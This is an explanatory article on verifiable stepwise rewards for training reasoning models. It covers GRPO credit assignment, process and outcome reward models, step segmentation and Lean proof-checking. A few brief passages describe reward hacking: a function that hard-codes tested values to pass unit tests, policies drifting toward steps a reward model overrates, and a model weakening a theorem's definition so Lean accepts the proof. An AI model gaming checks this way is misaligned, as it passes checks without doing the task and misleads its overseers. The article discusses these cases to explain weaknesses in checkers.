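# Verifiable stepwise rewards: checking intermediate states to give credit to individual reasoning steps

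## What a stepwise reward is and why steps need credit

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempt and making well-scored behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use it heavily for mathematics, programming and other work that takes many steps of reasoning. Usually the model writes a complete solution and a program scores only the final answer. A verifiable stepwise reward scores an individual step by checking what the solution has established by that point. It is meant to improve credit assignment, which is deciding how much more or less likely training should make each part of a solution.

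Giving credit to individual steps matters now that solutions have grown long, because a single right-or-wrong verdict at the end has to cover the whole solution. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit-assignment methods, puts a solution to a grade-school problem at about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. In one reported set-up, agents repairing software took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

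### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, a rule for choosing the next action, and the state is the problem plus everything written so far. The full sequence the model writes on one problem is the trace (many papers say trajectory or rollout). A step is a part of the trace that can be judged separately, such as a line of algebra or a call to an outside tool.

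Policy-gradient methods turn a reward into a change in the model's parameters, written θ. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives an update that most of these methods share, here with the multiplier written as $A_t$:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The term $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to token $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the gradient in front of it is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely. The multiplier $A_t$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the token, or the trace it belongs to, turned out than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the token more likely next time, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it unchanged. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, reduces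 noise in the updates. A stepwise reward affects the model only by changing $A_t$ at particular places in the trace.

### Rewards from a program

Until about 2024, the reward usually came from a second model. People compared pairs of answers, and developers trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then trained the policy to score well with that model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe, kept the training procedure but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. It named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

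Lambert, who worked on that project, illustrates the method with the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model reasons to an answer and puts it in a marked box, and a short program extracts the number and compares it with 77. For code, the program runs unit tests, which call the model's function on inputs with known outputs. For example, a function for the Fibonacci numbers has to return 0, 1 and 55 for positions 0, 1 and 10. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, though some developers give partial rewards in proportion to the number of tests passed. The team first planned to call the method learning from "ground truth" rewards, but dropped the phrase because some problems have no single reference solution and many different correct programs can pass the tests.

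According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were the first models to be trained successfully this way, and the rest of the industry quickly followed. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), cautions that such rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality. It also identifies exploration as the main difficulty, because the policy has to search a huge space of possible responses for the few that earn any reward.

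### One number for every token

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a common way to turn these verdicts into advantages. Older methods trained a second large network to predict the eventual reward from each state, which gave different tokens different advantages at a considerable cost in memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to do without that network. The policy writes several traces for the same problem, each trace gets a reward $r_i$, and the group itself provides the baseline:

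$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If the first of four traces reaches the right answer and the others fail, their rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful trace gets a value of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failed trace gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a trace receives that trace's value. Successes get higher values when they are rarer. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 traces per question, and a lone success among 64 would get about +7.9.

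If all four traces fail or all four succeed, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Developers therefore discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Others filter problems before training. Lambert reports that many teams train only on problems the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Both methods save computation, but neither helps the model learn from a problem that it gets nine-tenths right and never finishes.

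Groups with mixed results have a different problem, because a trace is rarely right or wrong all the way through. Suppose the second trace in the example sets up the correct equation and solves it correctly, but then makes a mistake in the final subtraction. The tokens of the correct equation get the same −0.58 as the mistake, so the update makes the correct steps less likely too.

The opposite error, rewarding a wrong step, occurs when a trace reaches the right answer by luck. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly computed six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12, which is right. If this were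 the only trace in a group of four to reach the right answer, GRPO would give the false statement about days an advantage of +1.73.

More sampling helps correct the penalty on good steps in failed traces more than the reward for bad steps in successful ones. If a correct equation appears in many traces, and those traces succeed more often than the rest, its updates will be positive on balance in the long run. The individual updates are noisy, so this requires more traces. But if a bad step doesn't spoil the answer, the traces containing it keep succeeding, and a reward based only on the answer can't correct the error. Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter traces. It becomes much cruder in an agent's trace of dozens of turns, because one wrong tool call at turn 3 can make the task fail, and every sound action after it then receives the same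 penalty.

### Outcome rewards, stepwise rewards and process reward models

A stepwise reward applies to a particular step of the trace, while an outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result. In the prime-number example, the model's running totals are 5, 10, 17, 28, 41, 58 and 77, and a program could compare each with the true total. If the model wrote that 17 plus 11 is 27, the program could penalize that line but not the earlier sums. The procedure that judges a step is the checker, which papers often call a verifier. It may be a program, a proof assistant, a solver, a stored reference answer or a series of fresh attempts to finish the problem from that point.

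A process reward model (PRM) also produces a score for each step, but it is a trained model. Developers collect traces whose steps have been labelled correct or incorrect by people or an automatic procedure. They then train a language model to predict each step's label from the problem and the text up to that step. The older outcome reward model (ORM) learns only from labels on the final answer. The two are easy to confuse because an ORM can also produce a score at every token, but that score is a prediction of whether the final answer will be correct.

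*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checks derived from the declared input and output types of program components. The paper distinguishes a programmatic check from a PRM because the check needs no labelled steps and its verdict is "checked rather than predicted". A PRM has to extrapolate to steps unlike those in its training data, and a policy under training can drift towards steps that the PRM scores too highly. However, a PRM can score prose that no program can evaluate. Some developers combine the two methods by using a checker to make the labels and then training a PRM on them, though the policy still learns from predictions.

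A verifiable reward comes from a check, but the check can still be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that RLVR has no reward-model error and names one remaining failure, incorrect solutions that pass the check. For example, a function that only stores the three tested values would pass the Fibonacci tests above and get the full reward. Checkers also reject correct answers. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) points to imperfect extraction and matching of answers, and a program that compares strings will reject "0.5" when the reference says "1/2". Checking the steps instead of the answer requires more verdicts, which creates more chances for error.

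### Two founding experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of outcome and process feedback for a language model on a natural-language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter base model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, the share of test problems with a wrong answer. They also measured reasoning error (which they call trace error), the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one bad step, and estimated it on 200 problems per model.

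The most outcome-based model started from a prompt with five worked examples. Over several rounds, it wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and trained on those with the right answer. The most process-based model instead learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. At test time, both answered by majority vote over 96 samples. Their final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% for the outcome-based model and 22.3% for the process-based one, but their reasoning error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%.

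The researchers also trained a PRM. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that states something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, while that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This is called the first-error rule. After cleaning, 1,560 solutions with 9,856 labelled steps remained. In the table, "selection" is how the system chose among its 96 samples.

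| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

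The last row is an early example of using step scores to train the policy itself. At each step, the policy generated 96 candidates, the PRM picked the best, and the solution continued from there. The policy then trained on the resulting solutions, but it did no better than the version trained with the ORM.

Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason in the ORM's scores, which agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the final-answer labels the ORM was trained on only 77% of the time. Learning to recognize a sound step was apparently easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers. The PRM was also not independent of the ORM, because the researchers had so few labels that they started it from the ORM's parameters.

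The reasoning-error figures depend on how disagreements between raters are counted. If a step counts as bad only when both raters objected, the error rate is 7.9% for the answer-trained model and 4.8% for the imitation-trained model. If one objection is enough, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%. The answer-trained model made more errors under both counts, and also when an outcome reward model (ORM) selected the solutions (12.4% against 4.4%), but the size of the gap is uncertain. Outcome supervision needed far less human-written text, with one to four tokens per question against hundreds for process supervision.

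*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to harder problems and far more labels. The OpenAI team used models built on GPT-4 and competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. Human labellers read each solution line by line and marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. They used neutral for ambiguous cases, such as a valid but unhelpful suggestion. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

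The team deliberately sent its labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset end correctly, yet 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. Both percentages reflect this selection and would differ in an ordinary sample, but they show that failed solutions can contain many correct steps, all of which an outcome reward would penalise.

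To test the reward models, Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and had each model choose one solution per problem. The PRM scored a solution by multiplying its step scores, which gave the estimated probability that every step was correct. Its choices were right on 78.2% of problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM was right on 72.9%, the ORM on 63.8% and the majority vote on 61.3%.

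The two reward models had learned from different solutions, which makes them hard to compare directly. The researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical data, using the large PRM in place of human labellers, and step labels gave better results at every quantity of data they tried. They attribute the earlier near-tie on grade-school problems to scale. In their view, a little process feedback performs about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and process feedback gains an advantage as the number of step labels grows.

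Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and used no reinforcement learning on it, so their result concerns selection among finished solutions. A model trained on the step scores would change in response to them, and may learn to produce whatever the PRM overrates. The experiment therefore leaves open whether rewarding the same step scores during training would produce a better solver.

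The labels took a lot of human work and were imperfect. *DeepSeekMath* estimates that roughly 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are wrong, despite trained annotators and screening tests. *ScalePRM* (2025) cites the effort required, 800,000 human judgements for just 12,000 problems, as a reason later developers turned to automatic labels.

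## Choosing the step and the question the check answers

Before developers can reward a step, they have to decide where it begins and ends and what makes it correct. Neither decision has a standard answer. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how researchers divide up reasoning and found no agreed definition of a step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that, as a result, process reward models penalize valid partial steps simply because the reasoning was divided at an awkward point.

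A short algebra problem illustrates both decisions. A model has to solve 3(x − 4) + 5 = 2x + 7, and the correct answer is 14. Its trace runs as follows:

1. It expands the bracket: 3x − 12 + 5 = 2x + 7.
2. It adds −12 and 5 wrongly: 3x − 17 = 2x + 7.
3. It solves that equation: x = 24.
4. It substitutes 24 into the original equation, gets 65 on the left and 55 on the right, and corrects the line to 3x − 7 = 2x + 7.
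5. It solves the corrected equation: x = 14.

The numbers are there for the reader. A real trace is continuous text, and a program has to find the boundaries.

### Cutting at line breaks, lengths and marker words

The most common rule is to cut at blank lines, since most models put one between paragraphs without any instruction. The rule takes almost no computation and needs only the text. However, models also put blank lines around equations. In an example from *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" becomes one step and the equation becomes the next, so the first step contains nothing to check.

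Small differences in formatting can change the number of steps severalfold. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a preregistered reproduction study, told models to put each reasoning step on its own line but split their output only at blank lines. A Mistral model's traces had a median of 2 steps under that rule and 8 when the same text was split at every newline. For the study's main model, the medians were 7 and 25. The study also excluded between 0% and 14% of traces, depending on the model, because of the blank-line rule.

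*Learning to Revise Reasoning with Segment-wise On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared several ways of dividing a model's reasoning into segments. Its method trains the model on pairs of texts, each consisting of one of the model's own segments and a teacher model's redraft. Cutting at full stops usually kept an inference together with its explanation, while cutting at commas could separate an operation from its justification. Newlines did nearly as well as full stops on one programming benchmark but worse on another. Blocks of 2,048 tokens nearly matched full stops on one mathematics test but did worse on problems from the 2026 AIME.

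Fixed-length blocks suit some checks better than others. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides a trace into blocks of roughly equal length and measures how much each block raises the model's probability of the correct answer. That measurement works even when a block stops mid-sentence, but checking whether the block follows logically from the previous one does not, because half a sentence may not assert anything.

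Another option is to cut at words such as "thus" and "wait", which often mark a finished thought or a change of direction. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) cuts at such tokens and then checks the answers the model reaches from each cut. In the algebra trace, a "wait" before step 4 would separate the wrong answer from the correction. But the method depends on the model writing these words. If the model corrects itself without one, the mistake and its correction end up in the same step, and a checker that looks only at the state after that step will miss the mistake.

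The number of cuts also determines how much computation the checking takes. Belkhiter and colleagues found that the output of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 14 steps on grade-school problems, 95 on MATH problems and 469 on AIME problems. The AIME steps averaged only 28 tokens. For shorter traces, Xiong and colleagues estimate the value of each state by finishing the problem 16 times from it. Doing the same for an average AIME trace would take about 7,500 completions.

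Xiong and colleagues therefore trained their models to divide their own solutions into steps. They wrote rules requiring each step to have one purpose and a continuous line of logic, and had a larger model divide correct solutions by those rules. They kept only the divisions that reproduced the original text exactly, and fine-tuned the smaller models on them. The average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for a 7-billion-parameter one, with almost no change in accuracy on MATH problems. This method adds a training stage, and it gives the policy control over the step boundaries at which it receives rewards.

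### Cutting where the model is uncertain

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid s_t)\log p(v \mid s_t)$$

The entropy of the model's next-token distribution is close to 0 when one token has almost all the probability, and about 1.39 nats when four tokens are equally likely. Several methods split the reasoning into steps at high-entropy tokens, on the theory that the model makes a decision there.

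To divide reasoning into steps, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pinpointing Crucial Steps*, start with the 5% of tokens that have the highest entropy. From these they keep only words that signal a transition, such as "thus", "however" and "first". They also require a minimum distance between cuts and align each cut with a sentence boundary.

Their justification is that the first token of a step tends to have the highest entropy. For a step made of tokens $T_1, T_2, \ldots$, they prove that

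$$H(T_1) \ge H(T_2 \mid T_1) \ge H(T_3 \mid T_1, T_2) \ge \ldots$$

The proof combines a standard fact, that knowing earlier tokens cannot raise the average entropy of a later one, with an assumption that $H(T_1) \ge H(T_2)$ and so on through the step. It depends mainly on the assumption. Luo and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that the distribution of $T_2$ becomes sharper once $T_1$ is known, but that only restates the standard fact and doesn't show that $T_1$ was more uncertain than $T_2$ in the first place. Even if every step began with an uncertain token, many uncertain tokens could also occur in the middle of steps.

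*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides reasoning into steps by cutting at the 2% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. The 2% figure comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of human thinking, which is weak evidence about tokens. The cuts tended to fall inside mathematical expressions, at choices of noun, and where the model settled on a final answer. Confidence was particularly high at line breaks. In the algebra trace, a cut could fall just after the "17" in step 2. This would locate the mistake precisely but leave an unfinished equation, which is awkward for a program that checks algebra.

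Belkhiter and colleagues likewise report that entropy-based cuts often split equations, and note that the method needs access to the model's internal probabilities. *Believe Your Model* (2026) found that cutting only at high-entropy tokens made the steps far too short, and set a minimum length of 200. *SHAPE* (2026) doesn't need complete sentences because it estimates the chance of success at each high-entropy cut by running short completions from there (for example, 16 tokens long).

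Entropy is also a poor guide to whether a step is good. *STRIDE* (Zhao, Dou and colleagues, 2026) compared correct and incorrect answers to the same questions and found that their entropy peaks were nearly indistinguishable. A developer can use entropy to choose which steps to check, but still needs the check to judge whether those steps are good.

Luo and colleagues' method averaged 51.4% on four mathematics benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 44.8% for ordinary GRPO. The method also changed the rewards, the training schedule and some of the training problems, so the comparison doesn't show how much the segmentation contributed.

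### Fields, tactics and turns

Developers can require the model to mark step boundaries so that they don't have to guess them. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) instructs the model to put each reasoning step inside numbered tags. If the instructions also require a field for a named quantity, such as the current value of x, a program can read the field and compare it with a stored value. Belkhiter and colleagues warn that models follow such formats unreliably and spend extra tokens on them. The program also checks only the field, so it may accept a correct value that followed from bad reasoning outside it.

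Formal proofs have exact boundaries between steps. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Each step is a tactic, a command that transforms the statement still to be proved, and the assistant accepts or rejects each one. But someone first has to translate the problem into the formal language.

For an agent, a step is usually one turn, which includes the model's message or tool call and the environment's response. A program can repeat the call or inspect its effect, for example by checking that a file now exists. But one turn can contain thousands of tokens, and a verdict on the whole turn does not show which of them deserve credit. Part of the state may also be hidden. Zhang points out that giving a model the recorded text again does not restore the database or web page it was using, and that the text alone may not be enough to determine whether an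 action helped or hurt. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods in Zhang's detailed audit, 32 explicitly address the difficulty of verifying intermediate steps.

A method can divide a reasoning trace into segments without rewarding each one separately. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) treats each segment as one action, but rewards only the final answer and estimates the segments' values from that reward.

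### Four questions about the same step

Once the boundaries are fixed, a checker can ask any of four questions:

- Does the step follow from what precedes it? This is local validity.
- Does it match a known correct value?
- Can the problem still be solved from here?
- Did the step raise the chance of solving it? This is progress.

For the algebra trace, a program can answer the first two questions by solving the equation on each line. It tests local validity by comparing that solution with the solution of the line the step was derived from, and it tests the step against the true solution by comparing the same value with 14. Step 3 passes the first test, because 3x − 17 = 2x + 7 gives x = 24, but fails the second.

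The table adds the other two questions and the first-error rule, which counts every step after a mistake as wrong too. The percentages are invented examples of how often a model would finish the problem correctly from each state, starting at 80% before step 1.

| Step | Result | Locally valid? | Matches true solution? | Still solvable? | Chance of success | First-error rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
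| 1 | 3x − 12 + 5 = 2x + 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80% → 90% | Pass |
| 2 | 3x − 17 = 2x + 7 | No | No | Yes | 90% → 40% | Fail |
| 3 | x = 24 | Yes | No | Yes | 40% → 30% | Fail |
| 4 | 65 ≠ 55, so 3x − 7 = 2x + 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 30% → 95% | Fail |
| 5 | x = 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 95% → 100% | Fail |

The problem stays solvable because the model can always return to the original equation. In other tasks, a locally valid step can make the problem unsolvable. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. For 4, 5, 6 and 7, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, give the solution 5 + 7 = 12, 12 − 6 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24. Starting with 4 × 5 = 20 is also correct arithmetic, but it leaves 20, 6 and 7, which cannot make 24.

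Matching a known value can also reject correct work. A trace might begin by subtracting 5 from both sides of the algebra problem, giving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 2. This step is correct, but the line won't appear in a stored solution that expands the bracket first. Comparing the equations' solutions instead of their text avoids this error.

A step can also be true and useless. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use the example of a model that simply restates the question. The restatement is accurate and leaves the problem solvable, but the chance of success stays the same. They define progress as the difference

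$$A(s_{t-1}, a_t) = Q(s_t) - Q(s_{t-1})$$

where $a_t$ is the step and $Q(s_t)$ is the probability of eventually reaching the right answer from the state after it. A reward for local validity would pay for every restatement, while a reward for progress would pay nothing.

Setlur and colleagues argue that process rewards should measure progress because the purpose of training is to reach correct answers. They say a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps while it searches for a solution. This is a good reason to tolerate such steps if only the answer matters, but a weaker one if people will rely on the reasoning itself, as a student reading a worked solution does.

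A step's progress also differs from the chance of success after the step. Xiong and colleagues contrast a step that raises the chance from 10% to 50% with one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. A common labelling rule accepts a step if any completion from it succeeds, so it would probably accept both. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter judge, labels that accounted for the change gave average scores of 60.5 and 61.9 on a test of finding the first error, compared with 53.8 for the common rule. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge showed no clear benefit.

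The estimated progress of a step depends on which model finishes the problem. A very capable model may succeed from almost any state, so the estimate for nearly every step is close to zero. A very weak model fails from every state, which also makes the estimates close to zero.

A step that checks an answer may not show progress either. Belkhiter and colleagues found that, in traces that ended correctly, the model first reached the right answer about a third of the way through, on average, and spent much of the rest verifying. Those later steps usually add little to the chance of success, although a habit of checking lets the algebra trace recover at step 4.

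Lee and Hockenmaier looked for the same divergence in published results for PRMs. A PRM's success at finding errors marked by people only partly predicted its success at choosing a solution with the right answer (R² = 0.69). Among PRMs trained from the same base model, those trained on estimates of future success were much worse at finding errors than those trained on correctness labels. Their term "progress" can add to the confusion, because it refers to whether a step belongs to a known solution.

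### When a trace corrects itself

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the first-error rule. It counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the context. Because later steps inherit the error, the paper treats their individual correctness as ill-defined and instead labels prefixes, each of which is the trace up to a given point. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too. The prefixes ending at steps 4 and 5 in the example are therefore correctly labeled as containing an error, but using that label to judge the latest step wrongly penalizes the correction.

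Formal proofs largely avoid this problem because a proof assistant rejects an invalid tactic before later steps can build on it. In ordinary text, a model can continue from an error, find the contradiction and go back.

Suppose a reward equals the share of steps before the first error. The full algebra trace would earn 1/5, but the model would have earned 1/3 if it had stopped at step 3 with the wrong answer. This reward would favour not checking the work, unless a reward for the final answer outweighed the difference.

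*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a scheme that avoids this. It gives every trace with a right final answer a reward of 1 and uses the share of correct early steps only when the final answer is wrong. The corrected algebra trace then gets full credit, but so does the faulty arithmetic in step 2.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested how existing PRMs handle self-correction. They collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one without errors and one in which the model made mistakes and later fixed them. Three openly available PRMs accepted 98%, 79% and 93% of the error-free solutions, but only 88%, 27% and 59% of the corrected ones. Some of these rejections follow directly from training on the first-error rule, since the corrected solutions do contain errors. That rule trains a PRM to detect whether a mistake has occurred, but the researchers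 needed to know whether the model had fixed it.

Yang and colleagues replaced the rule with two others. A step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong, while a step that fixes the error or starts a sound new approach counts as correct. In the algebra trace, steps 2 and 3 would fail and steps 4 and 5 would pass. Their PRM chose a correct solution from 64 candidates on 81.6% of MATH problems, compared with 77.8% for the best existing PRM. On AIME 2024, both PRMs scored 26.7%.

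Step 3 can be labeled in different ways. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls it an accumulation error, meaning a valid step that relies on a false premise, and distinguishes it from a native error such as step 2. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, marks a step as incorrect if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, but records the original cause. If a model mistakenly hears a dog bark and later chooses an answer because of it, the benchmark labels the later step as a perception error carried forward. Unlike a single pass or fail, these labels show whether an error was inherited, so a developer can decide whether to penalize step 3 as heavily as step 2.

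Self-correction can also make a bad step look good. If the model often corrects its mistake after step 2, many completions from that point will reach 14, and a rule that needs only one success will accept the step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) therefore uses a language model to find later corrections and decide whether they repair a flaw in the step being checked. The check had relied on known answers, but now it again depends on a model's judgement.

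### Matching the check to the task

A single design is unlikely to work everywhere. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried splitting reasoning into steps at sentences, newlines and tags, with rewards based on a language-model judge, matching intermediate values and entropy. None gave a useful training signal on either of its two datasets at any of three model sizes. Plausible rewards, where they existed, differed greatly between linear algebra and logical inference.

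Where the task allows, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks such as recomputing arithmetic, testing constraints, checking formal proofs and replaying tool calls. The table below adds tasks that need other methods.

| Task | Suitable step | Check | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or algebra | One equation or calculated value | Recompute it or compare solutions | Local validity, or match with a known value | Accepts true but useless lines |
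| Formal proof | One tactic | Proof assistant | Local validity | An accepted tactic may lead nowhere |
| Puzzle with a small search space | One move | Exact solver | Whether a solution remains | Needs a solver for that puzzle |
| Question with stored sub-answers | One required field | Compare with the reference | Match with a known value | May reject another valid route |
| Mathematics with only a known final answer | A paragraph or self-marked segment | Complete the problem repeatedly | Chance of success, or progress | Expensive, and later corrections can hide errors |
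| Agent using tools | One turn | Replay the call or inspect its effect | Whether the action did what it should | Hidden state may change the result |
| Argument that no program can decide | A complete inference with its explanation | Trained judge or PRM | Whatever its training labels measured | The verdict is a prediction |

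## Checking proof steps with a proof assistant

Formal proofs are one of the few kinds of reasoning in which a program can check every step without a reference solution. Much recent research uses Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. A model writes its proof in Lean, and Lean reports which tactics fail and where.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean proof starts with a list of hypotheses and a goal, the statement to prove. Each tactic closes the goal, changes it or splits it into several. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu et al., 2025) shows Lean's output for a short proof that moving the line y = −3x + 5 down 3 units gives y = −3x + 2. The hypothesis h contains the formula for y.

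| Tactic | What it does | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | For every x, y(x) − 3 = −3x + 2 |
| `intro x` | Fixes an arbitrary x | y(x) − 3 = −3x + 2 |
| `rw [h]` | Replaces y with its formula | (−3x + 5) − 3 = −3x + 2 |
| `ring` | Does the algebra | None |

Other tactics create goals. Induction replaces one goal with two, the base case and the inductive step, and the proof has to close both.

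Lean first elaborates the text, which means it runs the tactics, matches them with theorems in its library and fills in details that the author left out. It records the goals before and after each tactic, the tactic's start and end positions in the file, and any errors. If elaboration succeeds, it produces a proof term, a data structure containing the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. Lean's kernel then checks this term and accepts or rejects it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system's soundness depends on this check. Because the kernel checks only whole proofs, a stepwise reward has to come from the records of elaboration.

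Those records are precise, but an error in them isn't always a mathematical mistake. In another example from Ji and colleagues, a model had to prove that a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is irrational. It found a suitable library theorem, which required the fact that y is nonzero as a rational number. The model supplied the fact that y is nonzero as a real number. Lean reported a type mismatch at line 24 and printed both versions. A mathematician would hardly notice the difference, but a reward based on Lean's errors would penalize the tactic.

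### What an error-free tactic guarantees

A tactic without errors is locally sound, meaning that any proof of the goals it leaves would also prove the goal it started from. This is the local validity described in the previous section. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, therefore use Lean as an oracle (a checker that is exact for its task) for individual steps.

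A locally sound step can still leave a goal that can't be proved. For example, to prove that x · 0 = y · 0, a tactic can match the two sides part by part and leave x = y as the new goal. Proving x = y would prove the original equation, but x and y usually aren't equal, so the proof can't be finished from there.

More often, valid tactics make no progress. Kim and Yun give the example of a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for all functions f on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). Their trained model wrote out the equation for nine pairs of small numbers, simplified the results and then called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers. Lean reported its first error there, because `omega` can't reason about an unknown function. The nine equations were all correct but brought the model no closer to a proof. The reward penalized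 the final call more than the unproductive plan that led to it.

A proof assistant can accept a whole proof that doesn't prove the intended statement, as Lwin (2026) points out in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*. If a theorem says that a number is the greatest element of a set, a model could redefine "greatest" to mean only that the number belongs to the set. The theorem would look the same but be much easier to prove. Lwin's system therefore compares the statement with the original and lists the axioms the proof depends on. In one run on 100 software-verification tasks, all 100 proofs passed the benchmark's own rules, but only 89 passed a strict limit on axioms. Some of the software projects' existing lemmas relied on unproved statements.

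### Turning Lean's verdicts into rewards

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter models, STP-Lean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Both write a complete Lean proof in a single pass, with no reasoning in English. For each theorem, the model wrote four proofs, and Lean had 15 seconds to check each one.

Lean stores a proof as a tree, since one tactic can contain others, while the model writes from left to right. Kim and Yun extract the tactics from the tree and sort them by starting position. They then apply the first-error rule. If $j$ is the position of the first tactic with an error, tactic $k$ gets the reward

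$$r_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if Lean accepts the whole proof} \\ -0.05 & \text{if the proof fails and } k < j \\ -0.1 & \text{if the proof fails and } k \ge j \end{cases}$$

They subtract the group's success rate from each reward, so failures on easy theorems get a larger penalty. They add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage only at the first token of each tactic. That token usually belongs to the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, so it largely determines what the model tries next.

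Suppose one of the four proofs succeeds, so the success rate is 0.25, and a failed proof has five tactics, with its first error at the third. As in the earlier example, the GRPO advantages are +1.73 for the successful proof and −0.58 for each failed one.

| | Tactics 1 and 2 | Tactics 3, 4 and 5 | Any tactic in the successful proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic reward | −0.05 | −0.10 | 1 |
| After subtracting 0.25 | −0.30 | −0.35 | +0.75 |
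| Total at the tactic's first token | −0.88 | −0.93 | +2.48 |
| Other tokens | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

Tactics 1 and 2 are valid, yet the update makes them less likely, penalizing them almost as much as the mistake. Their first tokens get a larger penalty than under plain GRPO. If all four proofs open with the same valid tactic, its tactic-level credits add up to 0.75 − 3 × 0.30 = −0.15, so even an opening that the successful proof shares becomes slightly less likely. The scheme therefore does little to fix the problem that motivated stepwise rewards, which is that good steps in failed traces are penalized.

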